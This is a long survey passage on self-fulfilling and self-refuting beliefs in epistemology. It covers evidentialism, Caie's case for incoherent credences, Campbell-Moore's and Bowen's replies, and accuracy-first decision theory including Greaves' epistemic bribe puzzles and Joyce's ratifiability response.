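The dispute matters for *evidentialism*, the view that only evidence gives people reasons to believe things or to suspend judgment. Andrew Reisner argued against this view using Alice's number machine. If Alice has no evidence for either of the machine's fixed points, 2 and −2, but may still believe either one and no other number, then something besides evidence must be giving her a reason.

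*Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), a set of seminar notes, collects several replies. Alice could believe something less specific, such as that the machine will display 16, 2 or −2. Since 16 is the default, she will be right, and an evidentialist might say that she has evidence for this belief. Another reply is that she may not need a stable belief. Perhaps she should suspend judgment, notice that this makes the machine display 16, believe it will display 16, move on to 9, and continue until she gives up and starts again.

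A more serious reply is that Alice's reasons change once she forms the belief. Before she believes that the machine will display 2, her reason is that she would be right if she believed it. Afterwards she has ordinary evidence, because she believes it and her belief makes the machine display 2. She also no longer has her reason to believe −2. Many philosophers hold that a consideration is a reason for a belief only if someone could hold the belief on that basis, and Alice never seems to hold her belief on the basis of her original reason. This reply may defend evidentialism as an account of the beliefs people already have, but it does not explain how Alice comes to believe 2 in the first place.

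Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, examine a version of evidentialism that does describe the steps an agent should take. Suppose a claim is true if and only if a woman believes it, and her evidence is evenly balanced. She should first suspend judgment. She can then see that the claim is false because she does not believe it, so she should disbelieve it and continue to do so. The drawback is that she must suspend judgment while knowing that she will have to abandon that attitude at once.

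This procedure gives odd results for a simpler king. If he kills a prisoner exactly when the advisor believes that the prisoner will die, every prisoner lives. If he spares a prisoner exactly when she believes that the prisoner will live, every prisoner dies. The outcome depends on what he does when the advisor has no opinion. For Reaber's king, the procedure never reaches its second step, because a credence of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.5.

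Tal and Silva also describe a case almost identical to Reaber's. A high credence makes the claim true, a low one makes it false, and any credence in between makes its chance 0.0000001 higher than the credence. An advisor who started at 0.5 and kept correcting her credence would need four million corrections to reach 0.9. She is free to keep her credence only if the king matches it exactly, since even the slightest consistent bias on his part would give her a reason to change it.

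Tal and Silva propose instead that people may believe whatever their evidence puts them in a position to know. Someone who knows that either of two beliefs would be true if she held it may then adopt either. They still count this as evidentialism, because she forms the belief on evidence about what she could know and keeps it on ordinary evidence that it is true. They admit that the proposal has serious drawbacks. One version implies that no false belief is rational, and another seems to let small children believe anything, because they have no concept of being in a position to know.

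In *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, Ziska (2015) argues that evidentialism is false even if usefulness is never a reason to believe. When it is up to someone whether she will do something, practical reasoning can give her both an intention and a belief that she will act on it. She does not predict her action from her intention, and Ziska thinks she should not, because an intention she is free to change is weak evidence of what she will do. He therefore rejects the order of events that Paul describes. He finds a precedent in Descartes, who thought that people must sometimes choose without knowledge and then stick to their choice as firmly as if the reasons for it had been clear.

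Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, returns to the question of whether people can choose their beliefs, which most twentieth-century epistemologists denied. Schwarz (2025) argued for keeping old beliefs, as in his case of the duplicated brain, partly because people could otherwise tamper with their evidence to become more confident of pleasant things they cannot control. That is a good reason to distrust a convenient change of mind about most subjects, but it does not apply to the advisor, because her confidence that a prisoner will live saves him.

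## A claim that is true only if you doubt it

Unlike the king's advisor, who is right whatever credence she has, a person can be in a situation where any credence she has is wrong. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example by Hilary Greaves about an employee who hopes for a promotion. Her boss is insecure and will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. Suppose the employee is Ruth, who still knows exactly what her credences are, and let B be the claim that she will get the promotion. B is true if her credence in B is below 1/2, and false otherwise.

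The reaction function is therefore

f(c) = 1 if c < 1/2, and f(c) = 0 if c ≥ 1/2.

There is no fixed point, because one below 1/2 would have to equal 1, and one at or above 1/2 would have to equal 0. If Ruth's credence is 0.3, she will get the promotion. She can work this out, so she ought to be certain that she will get it. But she can also work out that if she becomes certain, she won't get it. In Greaves's own version, the boss reacts gradually, so the chance of promotion is 1 − c, where c is Ruth's credence, and a credence of 0.5 is correct.

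The case also works without a boss if B is the sentence "Ruth's credence in this sentence is below 1/2", which is partly about her own credence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls this the *Probabilistic Liar*, after the liar paradox about the sentence "This sentence is not true". Campbell-Moore argues that banning such sentences from the language would also make it impossible to describe ordinary situations like the promotion.

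### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that a rational person's credences can break the laws of probability. One of his arguments, which Bowen sets out, assumes only that Ruth can tell which side of 1/2 her credence is on, which is much weaker than perfect introspection. If her credence is at least 1/2, she is more than 50 percent confident that it is at least 1/2, and if it is below 1/2, she is more than 50 percent confident that it is below 1/2.

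1. Suppose her credence in B is below 1/2. Then she is more than 50 percent confident that it is below 1/2.
2. She knows that B is true exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2, so her credence in B should also be above 1/2. This contradicts the supposition.
3. Her credence in B is therefore at least 1/2. So she is more than 50 percent confident that it is at least 1/2, which means that she is more than 50 percent confident that B is false.
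4. Her credences in B and in its negation add up to more than 1, although the laws of probability require them to add up to exactly 1.

Either Ruth sometimes cannot tell what she thinks, or her credences break the laws of probability. Caie preferred to give up the laws because he found it hard to believe that rationality could require people to be poor judges of what they think.

His other argument is about accuracy. Suppose we measure Ruth's inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of her credences in B and in not-B, counting truth as 1 and falsity as 0. Since her credence in B determines whether B is true, we can calculate how inaccurate any pair of credences would be if she held them.

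| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | Is B true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

No pair has a smaller error than the last one. If Ruth's credence in B is below 1/2, B is true and the error on B alone is more than 0.25. If her credence is 1/2 or higher, B is false and the error on B alone is at least 0.25. Among pairs that add up to 1, the best is 1/2 and 1/2, with an error of 0.5. So if Ruth should be as accurate as she can, she should be certain that she won't get the promotion and also have a credence of 1/2 that she will. Campbell-Moore reports that Caie's result holds for any measure of accuracy on which moving closer to the truth always helps and errors about true and false claims count equally.

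### What else the accuracy rule requires

Campbell-Moore published a reply to Caie in 2015 and expanded it in her thesis. She accepts his arithmetic but rejects the rule behind it, on which people should have whatever credences would be most accurate once they had them. She shows that the rule has several other consequences:

- It conflicts with introspection. Take a claim that is true exactly when Ruth's credence in it is at most 1/2. Under the rule, her credence should be exactly 1/2, which makes the claim true. But the claim is equivalent to "my credence is at most 1/2", so she is only 50 percent confident of a plain fact about her own mind. Giving up the laws of probability has not saved introspection.
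- It separates claims that are trivially equivalent. Ruth should have a credence of 1/2 in B but a credence of 0 in a sentence such as "B or B". Campbell-Moore credits this observation to Benja Fallenstein.
- It can favor negative credences. If a claim is true exactly when Ruth's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2, her most accurate credence is −1/4. We can simply forbid negative credences, but then accuracy no longer explains what is wrong with them.
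- It depends on how we measure accuracy. Take a claim that is true if Ruth's credence in it is at most 0.5, and also true if that credence is at most 0.6 while her credence in the negation is at least 0.2. Under squared error, the best credences are 0.6 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation, with a total of 0.20. Credences of 0.5 and 0 give 0.25. The logarithmic score, which penalizes each credence by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, reverses the order, with totals of 0.73 and 0.69.

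Both measures in the last example are *proper scoring rules*, which means that when people's beliefs don't affect the facts, they expect to do best by reporting their true credences. In ordinary cases, both measures support the laws of probability, so the choice between them usually doesn't matter.

Campbell-Moore proves that accuracy does not support any weaker set of laws either. In a rich enough language, for any pair of credences close enough to 1 and 0, there is a claim for which the rule requires exactly that pair.

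The familiar arguments about betting don't help either. Suppose Ruth will buy or sell a ticket worth £1 if B is true, at a price equal to her credence in B. If her credence is 0.6, she buys the ticket for £0.60, B is false and she loses the £0.60. If her credence is 0.3, she sells the ticket for £0.30, B is true and she pays out £1, losing £0.70. She loses at least £0.50 whatever her credence is. Campbell-Moore concludes that Ruth should not bet at her credences here.

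Instead of Caie's rule, Campbell-Moore proposes that Ruth should judge other credences by the facts as they are, given her current credences. Suppose her credences are 1/3 in B and 2/3 in not-B. B is then true, so the most accurate credences would be 1 in B and 0 in not-B. But if she adopts them, B becomes false and the most accurate credences would be 0 and 1, so under this rule she always has reason to change her credences again.

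Ruth could settle on a set of credences if she calculated her expected accuracy in the usual way, weighting each possibility by her own credence in it. Whatever coherent credences she had would then look best to her, including 1/3 and 2/3. Campbell-Moore objects that this calculation leaves out what Ruth knows about herself. In Campbell-Moore's example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails but also certain that she is certain it landed heads, and the usual calculation gives no reason to fault her.

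### Whether an ideal agent has a way out

Reaber uses the term *theoretical dilemma* for a situation in which no belief is rational, by analogy with a moral dilemma, in which every choice is wrong. It seems obvious to him that no theoretical dilemmas exist, but he thinks every argument that they are impossible fails. In his example, the mind reader reacts to Ruth as the friend on the far bank reacted to the jumper, so the chance of A is about 0.9 if her credence in A is at most 1/2 and about 0.1 if it is higher.

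People have often suggested to Reaber that Ruth should make the distance between c and f(c) as small as possible. With B, the best she can do is a credence of 1/2, which is still 1/2 away from the chance. Sometimes there is no closest credence. If f(0) = 1/2 and f(c) = c/2 for every higher credence, Ruth can always reduce the distance by choosing a smaller credence above 0, but at 0 the distance is 1/2. It is also unclear how to measure the distance. A credence of 0 in something with a known chance of 0.1 may be worse than a credence of 0.5 in something with a known chance of 0.61, although the gap is smaller. Reaber's main objection is that it makes no sense to have a credence that differs at all from a chance one knows.

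Another suggestion is that rationality cannot demand the impossible, so some credence must be permissible. Reaber replies that a more permissive theory would have to let Ruth violate the Principal Principle, break the laws of probability, or ignore her evidence that the chance depends on her credence. Caie's view is one such theory. Reaber thinks such a theory at best changes which cases we call irrational, without making them any less strange.

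Real credences are also vague, so perhaps Ruth could be a borderline case of having a credence of at most 1/2. But an ideal agent might have perfectly definite credences, and Reaber thinks it would be bad enough if dilemmas were possible for such an agent. Even with vague credences, Ruth might not escape the dilemma. The mind reader can decide in advance whether to set the chance at 0.1 or 0.9 in each borderline case. If Ruth can tell which chance she will get, and her credence is clearly between 0.1 and 0.9, it still won't match the chance.

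Many philosophers think that a rational person's credence can be *imprecise*, covering a range such as 0.2 to 0.7. If Ruth may have any range that includes the resulting chance, she always has an option, because the range from 0 to 1 includes every chance. But if the mind reader responds to that range by setting the chance at 0.1, Ruth knows the chance is 0.1, and the Principal Principle requires a credence of 0.1. Reaber points out that philosophers usually defend imprecise credences for people who don't know the chances, but Ruth knows the chance.

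### Suspending judgment

Bowen draws on theories of the liar paradox that allow a third option besides truth and falsity. Full belief likewise allows three options, since a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Bowen argues that Ruth should suspend judgment about B. He represents this by an imprecise credence, because a credence of 1/2 would make B false.

Bowen represents Ruth's attitude with a set of credence functions, and only what holds in all of them counts as her opinion. If every function makes rain at least as likely as snow, she thinks rain is at least as likely as snow. If the functions differ on whether B is more likely than rain, she has no opinion on that comparison. This account departs from the laws of probability much less than Caie's does, because each function in the set can still satisfy those laws.

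Solutions to the liar paradox often face a *revenge problem*, in which a new sentence causes the same trouble for the solution. Bowen accepts that this solution does too. One example is a claim that is true exactly when Ruth has a low credence in it or suspends judgment about it. If she suspends judgment, the claim is true, and she knows it. Bowen answers that her attitude to such a claim should itself be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which of several sets of credences she has. Someone can then construct a claim about indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen gives the same answer one level up, and so on without end.

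Bowen therefore recommends different attitudes to B and to the revenge claims, although she classifies them all as indeterminate. She argues that there may be no single right attitude to all indeterminate claims. In *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, Bowen (2023) still calls it unclear whether any norm prescribes an attitude to such claims.

### People who don't know their own credences exactly

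Reaber is more hopeful about people like us. A real boss can't distinguish a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501. If Ruth's credence is near 1/2, he might react either way, so the chance she should expect falls gradually as her credence rises. The function is then continuous and, by Brouwer's theorem, has a fixed point. But this helps only if Ruth is sure that her boss's judgment is inexact.

Ruth's knowledge of her own mind may also be inexact. Suppose she faces the mind reader with a credence of 1/2 in A and is 50 percent confident that her credence is above 1/2. She then expects the chance to be 1/2, as in the Guessing Game, and this matches her credence. The same credence works for B if she is 50 percent confident that her credence in B is below 1/2. Caie objected to the idea that rationality could require poor self-knowledge, but most people have poor self-knowledge anyway. Reaber's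 own worry is that people can't control how their introspection fails, so Ruth can't count on hers failing in the right way.

He also describes a dilemma that does not depend on any sharp line between credences. Suppose Ruth always blushes when she is confident of A, never blushes when she doubts it, and may or may not blush in between. She can always feel whether she is blushing. A is unlikely if she is blushing at time t and likely if she isn't. So if she is confident of A at t, she knows that A is unlikely, and if she doubts A, she knows that it is likely. If she is in between, she still knows whether A is likely or unlikely, because she knows whether she is blushing.

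Reaber isn't sure that any real condition is this reliable. Ruth would also have to know exactly when t arrives, and if time is continuous, she might reasonably be sure at every moment that it isn't t. He thinks his arguments make a passable case that people like us never face a strict dilemma, though none is conclusive. They all rely on inexactness in the measurement, the timing or Ruth's self-knowledge, so they don't help an ideal agent who faces an exact mind reader.

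### The credence it would be rational to have

Inexact self-knowledge doesn't help with a related paradox about the credence that an ideally rational person would have. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, considers the sentence L, "The rational credence in L is 0". His argument uses a principle that resembles Moore's observation about the rain. For any claim A, the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is itself 0. The paradox takes four steps:

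1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. Since L is equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0", the rational credence in "L and L" is 0. So the rational credence in L is 0.
3. But that is just what L states, so we have proved L.
4. It can't be rational to have a credence of 0 in something we have proved, so the rational credence in L is not 0. This contradicts step 2.

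Caie's proof assumes that a person can always tell which side of 1/2 her credence is on, and it relies on stronger principles of logic than Schechter's does. Schechter's proof uses only simple rules about "and", the principle about rational credence and a few plausible assumptions about proof.

Schechter thinks the best response may be to give up the principle, but the principle is so weak that giving it up would seem to mean giving up any principle of its kind. Accepting the contradiction doesn't help much, because a similar argument shows that every claim has a rational credence of 1. One could instead say that L has no rational credence, although L seems meaningful. The remaining options are to replace rational credence with a hierarchy of different notions, none of which works normally for every sentence, or to deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L. Schechter concludes that every response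 requires giving up something very plausible.

### What Ruth does over time

If Ruth keeps correcting her credence in B, she may go back and forth. Reaber uses the example of an inexact brain scanner to show how this could happen to a fairly ordinary person. The scanner starts to glow when Ruth's credence in A rises to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, and stops when her credence falls to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. At some point it pops and no longer responds to her. If it is glowing when it pops, the chance of A will be about 0.1, and otherwise about 0.9. Ruth can see the scanner but has no clock.

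Suppose the scanner isn't glowing and Ruth's credence in A is 0.75. She must think there is about a 19 percent chance that it will be glowing when it pops, since otherwise her credence should be nearer 0.9. If it now starts to glow, her situation is reversed, and her credence should drop to about 0.25. That may turn the glow off and send her credence back up. Reaber tentatively concludes that her credence will swing rapidly between the two ranges. It might settle for a while, but even then she has to expect that it may well swing again before the pop. He can't say what would start the next swing, because it is unclear what new information she could expect to get.

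Ruth's credence might also settle down. In one of Campbell-Moore's theories, her credence at each step is the proportion of earlier steps at which B was true. If she starts certain of B, B is false and her next credence is 0. B is then true, so her next credence is 1/2, followed by 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Her credence approaches 1/2, but B is false whenever it is exactly 1/2 and true whenever it is just below. (Logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical claims, also end up near the threshold on claims like B.) This theory keeps standard logic and probability, but it is hard to say which step is the correct one.

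Finally, Ruth might stop having a precise credence. Campbell-Moore (2018), in *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, recommends this for anyone who, whatever opinion she adopts, wants to change it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, had already developed a theory in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities. The theory avoids the conflict with introspection if the principle of introspection is stated in terms of truth. But some sentences of the form "P or not P" no longer have a probability of 1.

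Another of her theories uses sets of credences. A set is stable if correcting each credence to fit the facts it would produce gives back the same set. For B, the set containing only 0 and 1 is stable. If Ruth's credence were 0, B would be true, so the accurate credence would be 1. If it were 1, B would be false, so the accurate credence would be 0. Correcting both credences swaps them, which leaves the set unchanged. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* extends this approach to other situations that seem to leave a person with no rational belief.

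This works for a sentence about Ruth's own credence if we accept that the sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false. It is less convincing for the promotion, because her boss has to decide one way or the other. If Ruth knows how he reacts to someone with no precise credence, she knows whether she will get the promotion, and Reaber's objection applies again.

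## Choosing credences for accuracy when they affect the truth

Caie's accuracy argument relied on the rule that people should have whatever credences would be most accurate once they had them. The rule matters outside the promotion case too, because many philosophers want to explain all the standards of rational belief by accuracy. On this *accuracy-first* view, as Konek and Levinstein explain in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), the laws of probability, conditionalization and the Principal Principle are binding because following them is a good way to get accurate credences. The early proofs covered only cases in which the facts do not depend on the credences a person adopts. In 2013 Hilary Greaves looked at cases in which they do, and tested several versions of the rule on five puzzles:

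- Promotion: The insecure boss reacts gradually. If the employee's credence that she will be promoted is x, the chance is 1 − x.
- Leap: Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance is x.
- Arrogance: A man wonders whether he is arrogant, and takes a low credence that he is as a sign that he is. Supposing that he will end up with a credence of x, his credence that he is arrogant is 1 − x. His opinion has no effect on his character.
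- Embezzlement: Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague predicts Charlie's beliefs very reliably, and the more confident he expected Charlie to be of his guilt, the more likely he was to scramble some files, leaving each statement in them as likely to be false as true. Charlie has read the files and needs credences about the theft and about each statement.
- Imps: Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2. Emily needs a credence about each of the eleven children.

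In Promotion, Leap and Imps, the credence helps cause the facts. In Arrogance and Embezzlement, the credence is only evidence about them, as in Newcomb's problem, because the man's character and the state of the files are already settled.

### Adopting a credence as an act

*Epistemic decision theory* treats adopting a credence as an act, and recommends the act with the highest expected accuracy. This doesn't require people to be able to choose their beliefs, since an observer could use the same calculation to assess someone else. Greaves measured inaccuracy by squared error. If a person adopts a credence of x in a claim that then has probability p, her expected error is

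p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

On the *evidential* version of the theory, p is the person's credence in the claim given that she adopts x. On the *causal* version, p is how likely she thinks the claim would be if she adopted x. To calculate expected accuracy on the causal version, Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, lists the hypotheses about how the facts depend on what the person does, works out how accurate the act would be under each, and averages the results, weighted by the person's credence in each hypothesis.

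The two versions agree when the credence causes the facts. In Promotion, p is 1 − x, so the expected error is x³ + (1 − x)³. This is 1 when x is 0 or 1, and its minimum is 0.25, at x = 1/2. The employee should therefore have a credence of 1/2, which is also the only fixed point.

In Leap, p equals x, so the expected error simplifies to x(1 − x). This is 0 if Bob is certain that he will make the leap or certain that he won't, and more than 0 for every credence in between. As with the king's advisor, every credence matches the chance, so all of them meet the fixed-point requirement, but only 0 and 1 minimize expected error. A credence of 0.5, for example, matches Bob's chance of success but is certain to be 0.5 away from the truth.

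This is the accuracy argument for extreme credences. It applies wherever there are several fixed points, because the expected error at a fixed point c is c(1 − c), which shrinks as c moves away from 1/2. It gives Bob no reason to prefer one extreme to the other.

A credence that is not a fixed point can also have the lowest expected error. For the woman at the stream, whose chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5c, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1c. It is 0.24 at her fixed point of 0.4, but only 0.2 if she is certain that she will fail. Under the rule, she should therefore be certain of failing while knowing that she has a 0.2 chance of success, which violates the Principal Principle. As with the coin that Perdomo and colleagues described, the wrong credence has the lower expected error because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

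Imps has the most troubling result. Suppose Emily's credence in the child in front of her is x, and her other credences match the chances. Her total expected error is

(1 − x)² + 10(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she accepts what she sees, she makes no error about that child but an error of 0.25 about each of the other ten, for a total of 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, she makes an error of 1 about that child and none about the others, who will all come out, for a total of 1. Between these two credences the total rises with x, so according to the theory she should ignore what she sees. Greaves called this an *epistemic bribe*.

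Whether taking the bribe makes Emily more accurate overall depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, the total would be 1 whatever x was, and with fewer she would do best to believe what she saw. Other measures of accuracy put the threshold elsewhere, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure someone could design a bribe that improves overall accuracy.

### A choice that undoes itself

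The evidential and causal versions give different results for Arrogance. On the evidential version, the calculation is the same as for Promotion, and the man should have a credence of 1/2. On the causal version, his choice of credence makes no difference to whether he is arrogant, so p is the credence he has now. The expected error is smallest when x equals p, so he should keep that credence.

Suppose his credence that he is arrogant is 0.3. Realizing that he is going to adopt 0.3 gives him evidence about himself, which raises his credence to 0.7. The causal theory now recommends 0.7. But if he expects to adopt 0.7, his credence falls back to 0.3.

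Greaves considered a remedy taken from Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, who had studied similar instability in practical decisions. They represent deliberation as a gradual change in a person's credences about which act she will perform. She compares each act with the average value of the acts she might perform, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to perform each. Her credences then change under two conditions:

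- She may become more confident that she will perform an act only if it looks better than that average.
- If any acts look better than the average, she must become more confident that she will perform one of them.

As her expectations change, her view of the facts may change, which may in turn change her view of which acts are best. Deliberation ends when no act looks better than the average.

In Arrogance, a man whose credence that he is arrogant is 0.3 must expect to adopt 0.7 on average, but the act that looks best to him is adopting 0.3. Suppose he shifts a tenth of his credence to that act, then repeats this with whichever act now looks best. His credence that he is arrogant goes from 0.3 to 0.34, 0.372 and 0.398, and on towards 0.5. At 0.5 he expects to adopt 0.5, and learning that he has done so changes nothing. For the same reason, moving part of the way worked for the forecaster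 whose corrections swung between 0.3 and 0.7.

The table gives the recommendations of all three versions.

| Puzzle | Evidential | Causal | Causal with deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | The current credence, which may then change | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | Deny the theft | Accept the theft | Accept the theft, with 1/2 in each statement |
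| Imps | Deny the child | Deny the child | Deny the child |

Embezzlement involves a bribe like the one in Imps if the files contain ten statements and the colleague's predictions are perfect. On the evidential version, Charlie should take the bribe, because disbelieving the theft would be a sign that nobody had scrambled the files. On the causal version, he should refuse it, because his beliefs now can't unscramble the files. As he deliberates, he expects to be certain of the theft, so he concludes that the files are scrambled, and this settles what he should think about the statements.

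Deliberation doesn't help with Imps, because the children react to the credence itself. Whatever Emily expects to believe, denying that the child is there looks better than accepting it, and she ends up certain that she will take the bribe. Konek and Levinstein report that Greaves concluded from this that an accuracy-first theory cannot capture what people ordinarily mean by rational belief.

Another problem is which credences deliberation should start from. In a practical decision, a person takes her credences about the world as given and chooses an act. Here she is choosing the credences, but she needs some initial ones to calculate which would be most accurate. If she uses the credences she already has, any faults in them may carry over to the recommendation, and if the initial credences are only a device for the calculation, it is unclear why she should trust them.

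This is awkward in Leap, where certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally good. Bob can therefore finish deliberating with his expectations evenly divided between them. His credence that he will make the leap is then 0.5, a credence the theory forbids him to adopt.

### Judging the belief instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein defend the accuracy-first view by separating the act of coming to have a credence from the state of having it. They take the distinction from Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man takes margarine when butter is on his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record.

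On this view, acts are good if they make the world fit what someone wants, while beliefs are good if they fit the world. Choosing a credence because adopting it will make it accurate is like any other effective way of getting what one wants, and its benefit is practical even if the person wants only accuracy. Building a particle collider or reading one's sister's diary might also make one's beliefs more accurate, but nobody would be epistemically irrational for failing to do either.

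Konek and Levinstein therefore call a person irrational if she prefers some other set of credences to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. As under Campbell-Moore's rule, she judges credences by the facts as they are, given her current credences. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. The ten children are certain to come out, and there is a child in front of her. The most accurate credences are then 1 for all eleven children, so she ought to prefer them to her own. Adopting them would lower the chance of each summerhouse child coming out to one half, but that is an effect of the act of adopting them, so it doesn't count. Emily has no better credences to prefer only if she accepts what she sees and has a credence of 1/2 that each of the other children will come out.

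This needs one extra principle, because the bribed Emily's beliefs look fine to her when she judges them by her own mistaken credence. Konek and Levinstein reply that someone who knows the chances should estimate accuracy using the chances, not her own credences. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, because a mind reader could bribe a person to be wrong about the chances themselves.

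In Promotion, an employee whose credence is 0.3 has a 0.7 chance of promotion and ought to prefer a credence of 0.7. She has no reason to prefer a different credence only if hers is 0.5. In Leap, Bob may have any credence. In simple cases like these, where a person knows the reaction function and her own credence, the acceptable credences are exactly the fixed points. Konek and Levinstein's standard differs from epistemic decision theory as stable models differ from optimal ones in machine learning. For the woman at the stream, their standard gives a credence of 0.4, while epistemic decision theory gives 0.

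Their standard therefore leaves the selection problem unsolved, and in a self-refuting case no credence meets the standard. Konek and Levinstein accept this. They compare the boss whose reaction is all-or-nothing to a pair of buttons that pay money into Betsy's account. If she prefers one button, the other pays more, and if she has no preference, the first button pays more. Whatever she prefers, she ought to have preferred something else, and they blame this on the world, not on the theory.

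The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* likewise describes the norms in this field as mainly about states of belief. But the accuracy-first view began with the claim that norms are good means to accuracy, and Konek and Levinstein's norms sometimes require people to have credences they know are less accurate than others they could have adopted. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy to giving a partner a present she wants. One way to do this is to buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Finding out what she wants may work less reliably, but it is still a good way to match the present to her wishes instead of changing her wishes to match the present.

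Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* (2021), offers a different analogy. A trader can acquire either a new car or a used one. Both have the same market value today, but the new car will lose value as soon as she acquires it. She values a car for its market value, not for how it came to have that value, but she would be foolish to ignore how acquiring it will affect that value. So even if only accuracy makes a credence good, it doesn't follow that someone pursuing accuracy should ignore the effects of adopting that credence.

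The two analogies differ in whether there is something to match before the choice. The partner already has wishes, and in Imps a child is already on the grass. In Leap, Bob's chance isn't settled until he has a credence, so telling him to fit his beliefs to the world doesn't tell him which credence to have. The direction-of-fit argument therefore works much better as an objection to taking bribes than as an account of how someone like Bob should form a belief.

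### Whether rational belief aims at accuracy

Carr agrees that rational people may have a middling credence in cases like Leap, but thinks the accuracy-first view cannot explain why. In Carr's version, a reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do one. Before the teacher spoke, the student's credence in success conditional on this information was 0.5. Conditionalization therefore requires a credence of 0.5, while the causal and evidential rules both require 0 or 1.

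Carr gives three reasons to think that the evidence permits a credence of 0.5. The student might know from experience, or from neuroscientists who have scanned her brain, that she stays uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information also favors neither success nor failure, so that credence seems reasonable. And it would be strange for the same evidence to support complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

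Philosophers had already proved that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy, which seems to contradict the handstand case. Carr explains that their proofs use a different quantity, the one that Campbell-Moore criticized for leaving out what a person knows about herself. If the student's initial credence is 0.5, complete confidence that she will do the handstand has an expected error of 0.5, because the calculation includes the possibility that she is certain and fails. But she knows that if she were certain, she would succeed, and her error would be 0.

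So this quantity cannot be the accuracy the student expects to have, and Carr argues that nobody has explained why the student should maximize it. We can use the ordinary notion of expected accuracy and give up conditionalization, or keep conditionalization and stop claiming that rational belief aims at accuracy. Caie and Greaves keep the ordinary notion. Carr prefers to keep conditionalization, arguing that rational belief follows the evidence instead of changing the world to match the belief, but accepts that the rule then needs another justification.

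James Joyce, a leading defender of the accuracy-first view, suggested in 2013 that a person might do well to adopt certain credences and still be irrational for having them. In the same way, someone facing Newcomb's problem might do well to take a pill that would make her choose irrationally later. Carr replies that this could explain self-refuting cases, where the most accurate credences break the laws of probability. But Carr says it does not fit the handstand case, where complete confidence is coherent and perfectly accurate, and the only possible complaint is about how the student arrived at it.

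Carr also rejects measuring a credence's accuracy by its distance from the chance instead of the truth. Suppose the chance of the handstand will be 0.5 above or below the student's credence, unless her credence is exactly 0.79, in which case the chance will also be 0.79. By this measure 0.79 is the best credence, but Carr sees no reason to think the evidence supports success to that degree. Reaber's derivation gives 0.79 as the only rational credence for someone who knows all this about herself. The two views are compatible if a credence can be the only one not ruled out even though the evidence doesn't support it, much as 2 was for Alice's number machine.

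Under the ordinary notion of expected accuracy, the rule also requires perfect introspection, since someone who is wrong or unsure about her own credences would always be more accurate if she weren't. Carr finds this too demanding, because psychology is an empirical subject and a person could have good evidence that she misjudges her own mind.

### Better ways to refuse a bribe

Joyce kept the idea that adopting a credence can be better or worse for accuracy, but added a condition borrowed from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey called an act *ratifiable* when it is optimal if chosen, as Skyrms (1990) puts it in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. On Marxen's account of Joyce's 2018 proposal, more accurate credences count against a person's own only if those credences are ratifiable, meaning that no others would look more accurate on the supposition that she had adopted them.

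The bribe in Imps fails this test. On the supposition that Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, it would be more accurate to be certain that the ten will come out and that there is a child in front of her. So the bribe doesn't show that she is irrational to believe what she sees. Joyce's reason for the test is that people need credences they can use, for instance to make estimates and price bets. Marxen imagines Emily deciding whether to kick a football hard across the grass. She could hardly rely on her certainty that no child is there.

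In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that taking the bribe doesn't even make Emily more accurate. Greaves counted Emily's errors about eleven claims, but anyone with opinions about those claims also has opinions about their combinations. If Emily takes the bribe, she is wrong about "there is a child in front of me and the first summerhouse child will come out", and about many claims like it.

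Eleven claims allow 2,048 possible situations, and each set of those situations corresponds to a claim. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain she is in one situation but is actually in another. Half of the claims are true in both situations or in neither, and she is exactly right about those. The other half are true in only one of the two, and she is completely wrong about them, so her average squared error is 0.5. If she refuses the bribe, it is just under 0.25.

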